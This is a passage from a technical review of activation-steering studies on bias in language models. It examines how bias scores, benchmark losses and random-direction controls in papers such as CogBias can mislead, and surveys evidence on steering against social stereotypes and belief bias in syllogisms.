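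The paper doesn't specify the model or layer for these accuracy figures. Accuracy can't have collapsed at the same steering strength everywhere, since Qwen later kept 60% accuracy at layer 0 with α = 2.2. For Llama, the requirement to keep half the accuracy led to a choice of α = 0.1, presumably because stronger settings failed it. Llama's best settings in the first table, with α from 1.6 to 3.0, therefore probably left it unable to answer elementary questions.

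If a broken model chose randomly among the 11 options in a Judgment question, its answers to the two versions would differ 10 times out of 11, for a bias score of about 0.91. To score 0, it must give the same answer to both versions every time, or produce text that the scoring doesn't recognise as an answer and therefore doesn't count as biased.

Huang and colleagues don't state how they scored steered answers that they couldn't parse. In the behavioural experiments, they retried unparseable answers up to three times with a higher token limit, but they don't mention doing this for steering. Their formula adds 1 for each biased response and divides by the number of samples, so an unparseable response would count as unbiased unless they removed it. The paper doesn't confirm that this happened, but it would explain why the scores reach 0 and why random directions work so well, since any strong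 enough disturbance makes some answers unparseable. Publishing the share of unparseable answers at each steering strength would largely resolve the question.

### Steering towards "can't tell"

The Social loophole also causes problems in models that still work. BBQ, the dataset behind CogBias's Social family, has ambiguous questions, whose correct answer is "unknown", and disambiguated questions, whose context gives the answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that BBQ's own bias score for ambiguous questions is a product of two things:

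score = (share of questions where the model names a group) × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model names a group in 90% of cases, and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.36. If steering halves how often the model names a group but leaves the 70% unchanged, the score falls to 0.18, even though the model favours the stereotype as much as before when it does name a group.

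Li and colleagues tested this on all 11 BBQ categories in Qwen2.5-7B. They defined the direction as the mean difference between layer 18 activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then subtracted eight times each activation's component along it. Subtracting the component once would remove it, so subtracting it eight times reverses it and makes it seven times as large. They describe this setting as a stress test.

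The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The bias score on disambiguated questions, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in eight categories, and by 0.020 on average. In a check of six categories, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, but it did the same on 20.8% of disambiguated ones, where "unknown" is wrong. On disambiguated questions about religion, it changed 83% of answers to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 48% to 8%.

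For questions about age, steering along the learned direction reduced stereotyped answers from 50.9% to 43.0% of the total. But among the questions the model still answered, the stereotyped share rose from 51.5% to 55.2%. Random directions of the same length left the overall share almost unchanged, at 51.0%. The learned direction clearly mattered in this experiment, but it mainly made the model avoid answering. A random-direction control can't detect this problem, because it tests whether the effect is specific to the learned direction, not whether it is the intended effect.

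Li and colleagues also computed a direction from gradients, which measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's preference for stereotyped over non-stereotyped answers. Its average cosine similarity with the mean-difference direction was −0.016, about the magnitude typical of two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions (0.017).

Steering with a gradient direction worked better than steering with the mean difference on question templates that Li and colleagues had held out. It lowered the rate of "unknown" answers by 0.5 percentage points, while the mean difference raised it by 7.1. It also reduced the preference for stereotypes four times as much, though still by only 1.6 points. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 49.3%, slightly above the unsteered 48.3%, while the mean difference lowered it to 45.8%. Li and colleagues had built this gradient direction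 so that, to a first approximation, it wouldn't affect the score for "unknown", but gradient directions without that constraint did about as well.

Changes in the rate of "unknown" answers accounted for more than half of the change in BBQ score in 17% of the 99 configurations, and their median share was 4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering lowered the disambiguated score in all six categories tested and had little effect on how often the model answered. So a falling BBQ score can reflect a real change in preference, but researchers have to report the answer rate to show that it does.

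CogBias's Social score is more exposed to this problem than the original BBQ score. The Social score counts every definite answer to an ambiguous question as biased, whether or not the answer fits a stereotype, so it measures only how often the model gives a definite answer. A model that refused to answer any question would be scored as completely unbiased.

### Strength and layer

Huang and colleagues argue that bias falls steadily as the steering strength α rises. A regression over all 744 combinations of family, model, layer and strength gave a slope of −0.068, which they describe as the change in the bias score for each 0.1 increase in α. This can't be right, because raising α from 0 to 3 would then lower the score by 2.04, and the score can't fall by more than 1. The reported unit is probably a mistake. A slope of −0.068 for each increase of 1.0 would predict a reduction of 0.10 at α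 = 1.5, close to the 0.12 in the control experiments.

Some other results don't fit a steady decline either. In Qwen, steering at α = 0.1 lowered the Social score by 0.143 and the Response score by 0.151. In the control experiments, steering 15 times as strong lowered them by only 0.119 and 0.120. The paper doesn't give the layer for the controls, so it may have been different.

Even a steady decline in the CogBias score would be weak evidence that v represents bias. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts (2025)* measured steering on 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found that expression of a trait first rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. A model has to write coherent text to express a personality, and steering too strongly makes its text incoherent. A low CogBias score requires only that the model not give biased answers,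 so a model that writes nonsense can get one. General damage to the model would therefore also produce a steady fall to 0.

The text and the table for the preliminary sweep also disagree. In the text, Qwen reaches a score of 0 at an α of 1 or less and needs weaker steering than Llama, but in the table Qwen needs an α of 7 or 8 and Llama needs 3 to 5. The text also places the strongest effects around layer 40, while all the best settings in the table are at layer 0 or 10.

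The probes most often reached their highest accuracy at layer 40, while steering worked best between layers 0 and 15. This mismatch isn't very surprising, because the probes were close to 100% accurate at most layers, so layer 40 hardly stands out, and the detailed sweep didn't test any layer beyond 15. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* also found that measures of how well a vector separates two conditions don't predict how well it steers. If the effect comes from general disturbance, early layers may work best because more of the model's computation follows them.

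### CBMAS

Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) study steering strength and layer more carefully in *CBMAS*. They vary the strength, α, in small steps, add the vector at one layer, and read its effect at each later layer by converting that layer's activations into token scores as if it were the last. This gives a curve for each pair of layers, which can show a tipping point where the model switches from one answer to another. Comparing one steered model with one unsteered model would miss this.

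They built datasets of 200 examples for each of four behaviours: sycophancy, reassurance, deference to authority, and satisficing (settling for a good-enough answer). Each example has a user's message and two possible replies. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activation after "I choose (B)" from the average after "I choose (A)".

Their results are for reassurance in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. When they added the vector at layer 0, it strongly affected the preference for the reassuring reply at layer 1, but most of this effect had disappeared by layer 11. Only the last layer determines the output, so measuring the effect at layer 1 would greatly overestimate it. When they added the vector at layer 3 and measured the effect at layer 6, the preference rose steadily with α, while a random and a perpendicular direction left it flat. The model's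 overall predictions at layer 11 also changed little, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise.

Random directions had no effect here, in clear contrast to CogBias, but that doesn't show that the vector represents reassurance. In the printed examples, the reassuring reply is always option A, so the vector also captures the difference between choosing A and choosing B. Ismail and colleagues measure success as a rise in the score for "A" relative to "B". A vector that represented only the letter would therefore pass the same test, and random directions would still do nothing. Swapping the letters in half of the pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

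CBMAS has no results for anchoring and measures only the next token after the prompt. Its method would still be useful for studying anchoring, especially since the CogBias sweep reports little about what happens between the bias score first dropping and the model collapsing.

### Experiments where the direction matters

Gupta and colleagues come closest to steering against anchoring, in their tests of suggested answers and fake earlier answers. These cues pull the model towards a particular option, as an anchor does, but each is a letter in a multiple-choice question rather than an irrelevant number.

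To measure success, they count how many of the flipped answers (correct without the cue, wrong with it) steering restores and how many of the resisted answers stay correct. This avoids the loopholes described above, because a model that always gives the same answer, or no valid answer, would do badly on the second count. For each model, they chose the α that restored the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted ones correct.

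The table shows results for the five instruction-tuned models, averaged over biases. The random-direction column is the first column divided by the ratio Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Restored, learned direction | Restored, random direction | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 4.7% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 1.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 1.1% | 97.7% |
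| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 0.2% | 96.4% |

The learned direction restored 4 to 31 times as many answers as a random one. Gupta and colleagues used only one random direction per dataset, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the learned direction did better in all five models. Biases from suggested answers and fake earlier answers were among the easier ones to correct, at around 15–20%.

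The practical benefit is much smaller than the ratios suggest. With 100 flipped and 100 resisted answers, steering Qwen would correct 20 of the flipped answers and spoil 5 of the resisted ones, while steering Mistral would correct 13 and spoil 10. On the same questions without any cue, the steered models got 2–6% wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Steering every prompt is therefore worthwhile only if misleading cues are fairly common.

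Gupta and colleagues also steered against one bias with the direction from another. They used the α that restored the most answers, without the 90% requirement, which raised α from 0.1 to 0.5 in Llama and left it at 4 in Qwen. In Llama, a bias's own direction restored 29.2% of the flipped answers, another bias's direction restored 21.9%, and a random direction restored 0.8%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Directions from other biases were thus about three quarters as effective, which resembles the CogBias finding that another family's vector works nearly as well. Random directions restored far fewer answers, so the transfer is good evidence that the biases share something inside the model. The CogBias result lacks that comparison, so it could just mean that any vector works.

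Results on position bias fall in between. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions? (2026)* steered Llama-3.2-3B toward answering B on 200 items whose correct answer was A. Even at the very high strength of α = 400, random directions achieved only about 40% of the mean-difference vector's effect. The learned direction clearly matters, but without the random-direction control, a researcher would attribute too much of the effect to it.

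These studies differ from CogBias in several ways, so it isn't clear why their learned directions do so much better. Gupta and colleagues labelled activations by what the model did, steered at every layer but only at the final token, and used models about a tenth the size. Their stricter measure probably matters a lot, because random disturbance can easily remove a biased answer but seldom produces the correct one.

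A direct test on anchoring could use the slot-machine questions from *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which have known correct answers and anchors both above and below them. A researcher could compute a vector for each side from the cases where the anchor changed the model's answer, steer the model with it on new questions, and measure how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. If the learned vectors reduced the error and random vectors didn't, that would be good evidence that steering can weaken anchoring without just making the model stop responding to the question.

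## What does steering cost on standard benchmarks?

Steering strong enough to substantially change a model's behaviour often lowers its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by several percentage points. Huang and colleagues found near-zero losses for Llama in CogBias, but they measured them with much weaker steering than the large bias reductions required.

### Capability retention

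Capability retention is how much of its benchmark performance a model keeps under steering. Researchers usually run a benchmark with and without steering and compare the scores. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. If a model's accuracy falls from 50.7% to 46.8%, it has lost 3.9 points and kept 46.8/50.7, or 92%, of its score. That ratio overstates retention, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that guessed at random would still get about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a retention of (46.8 − 25)/(50.7 − 25), or 85%.

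The loss of benchmark accuracy should be measured at the same layer and steering strength as the bias reduction. Suppose weak steering lowers a bias score by 5 points with no loss of accuracy, while strong steering lowers the bias score by 30 points and lowers accuracy by 40. Reporting a 30-point reduction with no loss of accuracy would be wrong, because it would combine the bias result from strong steering with the accuracy result from weak steering.

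Steering strength can have a large effect on benchmark accuracy. In 2024, Anthropic steered a model with 29 features (learned directions in its activations) at nine strengths between −20 and 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply at more extreme strengths.

### The CogBias figures at matched strength

The table shows the steering strengths that produced the headline reductions of 26–32% and the weaker strengths that Huang and colleagues used at the same layers for the benchmark tests. The last two columns both use the weaker strength, so they can be read together.

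| Model | Family | α, headline reduction | α, benchmark tests | Fall in bias score (points) | Mean benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama | Information Processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama | Social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama | Response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | Judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen | Information Processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
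| Qwen | Social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen | Response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

The paper has no benchmark results at the headline steering strengths, so we don't know how much the steering behind Llama's large bias reductions would lower its scores on these 25 tests. In Qwen, the Judgment vector, which is the most relevant to anchoring, lowered benchmark scores the most. It reduced the average benchmark score by 19.0 points and the bias score by 13.5. The headline reduction used an even higher α, so it probably lowered benchmark scores further.

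The trade-off looks good for Qwen's Social and Response results, where steering reduced bias by 14 to 15 points and benchmark scores by about one point or less. But Huang and colleagues ran their random-direction controls only at α = 1.5, so it isn't clear that the learned directions matter at α = 0.1.

Huang and colleagues also fitted a regression to the benchmark changes and found that Qwen lost 7.7 points more than Llama on average. But two of Qwen's four vectors were about 20 times as strong as Llama's, so this gap doesn't show that Qwen is more fragile. For Social and Response, where both models used α = 0.1, the average loss was 0.7 points in Qwen and 0.4 in Llama. The regression's other main result, that Social and Response steering lowers scores by about 9 points less than Judgment steering, is also confounded by differences in vector strength.

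### Could the small reductions be chance?

The steering experiments used 100 samples per family. With a bias score near 0.5, the standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. If the steered and unsteered scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 7 points. Llama's reductions of 4.7 to 8.7 points would then be well within chance variation, and each of Qwen's would be borderline on its own.

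The real uncertainty may be smaller, because a steered and an unsteered model can answer the same questions. What matters then is how many answers change in each direction. If b answers go from biased to unbiased, c go the other way, and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the score falls by 6 points in a single run of 100 questions. If six answers became unbiased and none became biased, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the fall is probably real. If 20 became unbiased and 14 became biased, the standard error is 5.8 points, and the fall could easily be noise. The paper doesn't give these counts.

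Llama's score fell in all four families, by 6.7 points on average. Even if the samples were separate, the standard error of that average would be about 3.5 points, so a small real effect is more likely than none. But the data can't establish that Llama's bias fell in any particular family. Qwen's score fell by 13.9 points on average, which is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

### Ten easy questions

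Huang and colleagues chose the steering strengths for the benchmarks using the ten-question factual test from their preliminary experiments. Each question is worth 10% of the score, so the test can detect only large losses. It also counts an answer as correct whenever it contains the expected text, which causes errors in both directions. Five of the ten expected answers are written in digits, so a model that writes "seven" for the number of days in a week is marked wrong. A model that gives 100 as the freezing point of water in Celsius gets credit because "100" contains "0".

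The requirement that a model keep half of its accuracy on this test was very lenient. At the eight selected settings, the models scored between 60% and 67% on questions such as "What planet do we live on?" If the unsteered models answered all ten correctly, as they did in the preliminary sweep, steering lowered their accuracy on elementary facts by at least a third, a loss few developers would accept in a deployed model.

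This is hard to reconcile with Llama's benchmark results. At α = 0.1, Llama scored 60–63% on the easy questions but lost almost nothing on 25 much harder tests. The scoring rule could explain part of the gap if steering made the model write numbers as words. A change of software could explain more. Earlier experiments stored each model weight in 4 bits to save memory (4-bit quantisation). For the benchmarks, Huang and colleagues switched to another program and 16-bit weights, fixing seven bugs along the way. If they didn't repeat the bias measurements afterwards, even the last two columns of the table above come from different versions of the models.

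### Scores below chance

Some of the 25 benchmarks weren't working properly even without steering. Llama scored 0.5% on Winogrande and 3% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. Both models scored 0% on QuALITY, another multiple-choice test. The scoring program probably failed to extract the answers from the models' outputs. These tests can't detect harm from steering because the scores have almost no room to fall. Huang and colleagues flag the baselines as anomalous but keep them in the averages.

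A broken test can also hide losses on other benchmarks when the scores are averaged. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen scored 1.5% without steering and gained 21 points on average with it. Subtracting a bias vector is very unlikely to have improved Qwen's reasoning that much, and probably changed the form of its answers so that the program recognised more of them. Averaged over the four vectors, Qwen's mean loss is 7.8 points across all 25 benchmarks and 9.0 points without BBH.

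The near-zero averages for Qwen's weak vectors may also come from gains and losses that cancel out. Qwen's score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell by an average of 25.1 points across the four vectors. The paper gives a fall of 24.5 points as an example of severe damage from one of the two strong vectors. If the two weak vectors had no effect, the other strong vector must have lowered the score by about 76 points, far more than any loss the paper mentions. So at least one weak vector probably caused a large drop on ToxiGen, which a gain on BBH offset in the average.

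Formatting affects the measured losses too. Qwen lost 50.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when steered with one of the strong vectors. The model may have stopped answering correctly, or it may have given answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Either would be a serious problem for a user, but only the first would mean that steering damaged the model's medical knowledge. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a different steering method. Its steered models often solved a maths problem correctly, but their scores fluctuated because the metric was sensitive to format.

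### A stronger test on the same Llama model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also steered Llama-3.3-70B, but they measured benefits and drawbacks at the same settings. They used system prompts to tell the model to conceal its own mistakes or dismiss distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

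Adding a fixed vector at every token raised honesty scores from 24 to 75 and compassion scores from 25 to 78. At those strengths, honesty steering lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% by about 13 points, and compassion steering lowered it by about 7. Stronger compassion steering reduced accuracy to below 25%, the level expected from random guessing. These vectors don't target cognitive bias, and the two studies scale α differently. Still, the results make it doubtful that uniform steering could change this model's behaviour a lot while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

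Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept the text's coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, but the 13-point loss still occurred. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that a model's knowledge is intact.

They also tried steering only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a probe's boundary, pushing each in proportion to its distance from the boundary. MMLU accuracy was then 78.9% for honesty and 82.1% for compassion. Accuracy may have dropped less than under uniform steering partly because the steering was weaker, since honesty reached only 62 and compassion 71. Another selective method moved the activations of every such token to a fixed target. It raised honesty to 77 but lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points, more than uniform steering did, because many ordinary tokens also fell on the wrong side of the boundary.

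*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports losses of a similar size from steering with learned features. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Steering against social stereotypes

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison of steering with other debiasing methods. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model from 2023, and made a separate vector for each of eight kinds of social bias, such as age, gender and religion. They computed each vector from 300 pairs of BBQ prompts that differed only in the answer letter, with one prompt in each pair less stereotyped than the other. Each vector was the first principal component of the activation differences (their main direction of variation) rather than the mean difference.

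The layer and steering strength were chosen on validation questions, then tested on new ones. On the validation set, a strength of 1.6 raised BBQ accuracy the most, by 13.6 points, but lowered the MMLU score by 3.8 points. BBQ accuracy declined at strengths above 1.6.

The final test compared steering with three alternatives. Prompting added an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes. Self-Debias generated several answers, asked the model whether each was biased, and returned the first that passed. Fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights on the same BBQ data. The table averages results over the kinds of bias in each dataset, and higher is better in every column.

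| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Prompting | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on CLEAR-Bias, which uses adversarial prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. Fine-tuning did best on StereoSet, whose score combines language-modelling ability with the absence of a preference for stereotyped sentences. The BBQ gain of 12.8 points was measured on 4,800 questions, so sampling error is a minor concern. The vectors also improved CLEAR-Bias scores by 8.3 points without any training on that dataset, which is good evidence that they capture more than the format of BBQ.

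The abstract's claim that steering beat prompting and Self-Debias "in all cases" is wrong for religion. In that category, steering raised BBQ accuracy from 51.2% to 58.0%, while Self-Debias reached 62.0% and prompting 65.7%.

Steering lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points, the smallest loss of the four methods, but the alternatives were weak. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that its training went badly wrong. Adding one sentence about fairness to the prompt lowered the score by 16 points, and it's hard to see why that would remove knowledge of physics or law. Siddique and colleagues scored the text that the model generated, so some of these losses may again come from formatting. A more careful prompt or gentler fine-tuning could have changed the ranking.

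BBQ accuracy is a better measure than the Social score in CogBias, because half of BBQ's questions have a definite answer. A model that always answered "can't tell" would get about 50%, and the steered model got 65%. But Siddique and colleagues don't report the two halves separately, so steering may still have made the model refuse some questions it should have answered. They also didn't test a random direction or measure how applying all eight vectors at once, which a general-purpose chatbot might need, affects accuracy.

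*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) limited the loss of accuracy by steering only when a probe classified an activation as biased. In six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU and two sets of science questions changed by at most 0.4 points. The probe's training data included thousands of MMLU questions, so it could learn to classify them as unbiased, which partly explains the MMLU result. The science results are more informative because those questions weren't in the training data.

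The probe also mattered for bias questions. With steering always on, Llama-3-8B's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 13.6 to 0.7, but its overall BBQ accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. With the probe, accuracy rose to 90%, though the probe's training data probably included many of the test questions. Applying this approach to anchoring would require a probe that detects when an anchor is distorting an answer. The CogBias probes might not do this, because Huang and colleagues trained them to distinguish two kinds of guidance.

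### What a sound test reports

The most informative result is a curve of bias reduction and benchmark loss at every steering strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for steering methods on two Gemma models, using 11 measures of side effects. Methods with an adjustable strength generally did more damage as they became more effective. A researcher who needs a single setting can follow *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which selects the strength on held-out data and keeps it fixed in all later tests.

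Each point on the curve needs a confidence interval. For bias scores, the interval should be calculated from the paired answers and reported with the number of answers that changed in each direction. Intervals for benchmark scores matter just as much when a paper claims that steering does not reduce accuracy. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of one score is 3.2 points, so accuracy could have fallen by several points even if the measured change is zero.

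Benchmark results should report unusable answers separately. In one test in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), models steered at every token with the best versions of the competing methods answered MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. Such answers would count as wrong in a plain accuracy score, but might count as unbiased in a bias score. Yang and colleagues avoid having to parse written answers on multiple-choice tests by comparing the scores the model assigns to the options. This measures knowledge better, but it doesn't show whether the model can still write an answer. A sound test would report both, after checking that the unsteered model scores above chance.

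*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A bias vector can therefore change an ability even if the two directions look unrelated, so researchers shouldn't choose benchmarks by guessing which abilities steering won't affect.

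Some damage from steering shows up in open-ended tasks but not in multiple-choice questions. In ten-turn conversations, Herbster and colleagues found that uniform compassion steering raised the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18%. Strong steering also lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to 1,000. Yang and colleagues used a judge to score open-ended answers from 0 to 2. In the smaller Gemma model, a mean-difference vector raised expression of a target concept by 0.31 points but lowered relevance to the question by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. When they repeated the test in four other languages, the gain stayed at 0.31, while the losses in relevance and fluency grew to 0.61 and 0.58.

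## Does steering reduce belief bias in logical reasoning?

Steering reduces belief bias in most of the models researchers have tested, and in several it also improves accuracy. This is stronger evidence than any available for anchoring. But the largest gains come from methods that learn from arguments labelled valid or invalid, so these methods may work by classifying arguments rather than by removing a bias.

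### Four kinds of argument

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The prompt contains everything needed to judge validity, so every question has a known answer. Researchers can vary how believable the conclusion is without changing the logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) does this with 1,280 syllogisms about ten sets of categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table gives an example from each cell and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without reasoning first.

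| Cell | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines | 100.0% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats | 60.9% |
| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines | 67.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors, some labradors are not canines, so no dogs are canines | 98.0% |

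The content effect is the average advantage a model gets when belief and logic point to the same answer:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect is ½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)], or 0.348. The model is right 99% of the time when belief and logic agree and 64% when they conflict. All ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested had a positive content effect without reasoning, from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B.

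A model that answered "valid" to everything would have a content effect of 0, because it would do equally well on believable and unbelievable conclusions. But its accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of validity and believability, would be only 50%. Reporting both numbers therefore avoids a problem with the CogBias scores, which can make a model that steering has broken look unbiased.

### Belief bias or a habit of saying "invalid"?

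Some models reject most arguments whatever the conclusion says, and on an unbalanced test this can look like belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as accuracy on items where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. Conclusions made of nonsense words were counted as unbelievable. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing items are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 conflicting items. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. The largest bias in the study, 46.9 points, was for Llama-3.2-3B, which accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

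The low bias scores in the same study are more trustworthy. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, were at least 99% accurate and had a bias below 2 points. So by late 2025, strong models showed almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. The steering experiments use weaker models that still show it.

The largest set of these experiments is by Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Their content effect is a different measure from Bertolazzi's, although it has the same name. SemEval, a series of language-technology competitions, used a version of it in a 2026 task on syllogisms. It is the average of two parts:

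- The cross-plausibility part compares believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity, so it measures belief bias.
- The intra-plausibility part compares valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable, so it also picks up a preference for one answer.

Suppose a model's accuracies, in the order of the table above, are 95%, 75%, 40% and 60%. It answers "valid" too often, and its accuracy is 20 points higher when belief supports the right answer. The cross-plausibility part is 20 and the intra-plausibility part is 35 (the average of 55 and 15), so the total score, which averages the two parts, is 27.5. If steering makes the model answer "valid" less often, the accuracies might become 80%, 60%, 60% and 80%. The total falls to 20, but the advantage from belief is still 20 points. The score can therefore fall because steering corrected a preference for one answer, even if the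 effect of belief is unchanged. A score close to zero is more informative because it requires both problems to be small.

### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations. They asked each model to judge whether arguments were valid and, in a separate task, whether statements were true in the real world. For each task, they computed a mean-difference vector at the last token before the answer, using the model's own answers as labels. The validity vector contrasts "valid" with "invalid" answers, and the plausibility vector contrasts "true" with "false" answers.

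In the later layers, adding or subtracting either vector flipped nearly all of the model's answers on the matching task. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B (the paper's main text gives the lower end as 0.48). As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. These control vectors' similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

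Steering with the plausibility vector also changed judgements of validity, and steering with the validity vector changed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, the transfer rate was above 75% in at least one layer. In the other model, Qwen3-4B, it reached about 50%.

One interpretation is that the models do not fully distinguish "this follows" from "this is true". But "valid" and "true" both express approval of what the prompt says, while "harmless" and "broader" do not. The shared direction could therefore separate approving answers from disapproving ones, especially in late layers, where activations increasingly reflect the word the model is about to output. Asking whether an argument is flawed, so that "yes" means invalid, would help to tell these explanations apart.

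Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt and found that a 0.1 higher cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors predicted a content effect about 0.056 higher (p = 0.017). Some of this relationship comes from the method itself. Judging by the published accuracies, 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. A biased model's validity vector will therefore contain some plausibility just because of how the model sorted the arguments.

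That can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors for validity and plausibility overlapped about as much when the models reasoned step by step, even though their answers were then much less biased. In Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096. This suggests that overlap isn't enough to cause the bias, since a model can evidently have similar vectors and still judge most arguments correctly.

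### The task-difference vector

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task. They multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged arguments.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
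| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Steering nearly eliminated the content effect in both models, but Qwen2.5-32B made about as many mistakes as before. The content effect is the gap between accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree and accuracy on those where they conflict, and overall accuracy is the midpoint between the two. Steering therefore raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on conflicting arguments from about 64% to 79% and lowered it on the others from 99% to 86%.

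Steering appears to have made Qwen3-14B much better at judging arguments. But its steered accuracy of 96.70% may be a copying error, because exactly the same figure appears in the paper's main table for the model with step-by-step reasoning.

Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the steering strength from five values they tried on these two models, then picked the best layer for each. They don't describe a separate validation set, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The fall from 0.348 to 0.072 is still too large to be sampling noise, even with only 75 to 120 test arguments per cell.

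The vector comes from comparing prompts that ask about logic with prompts that ask about facts, so it may act like a stronger instruction to do the logic task. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that steering had separated the model's concepts of validity and plausibility.

### Vectors from correct and biased answers

Valentino and colleagues ran each model on 2,400 training arguments and subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. They added α times this vector at the last token of the prompt, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the model, and tested the steered models on 2,400 more arguments. The table shows the results for prompts without examples, with the content effect in percentage points.

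| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
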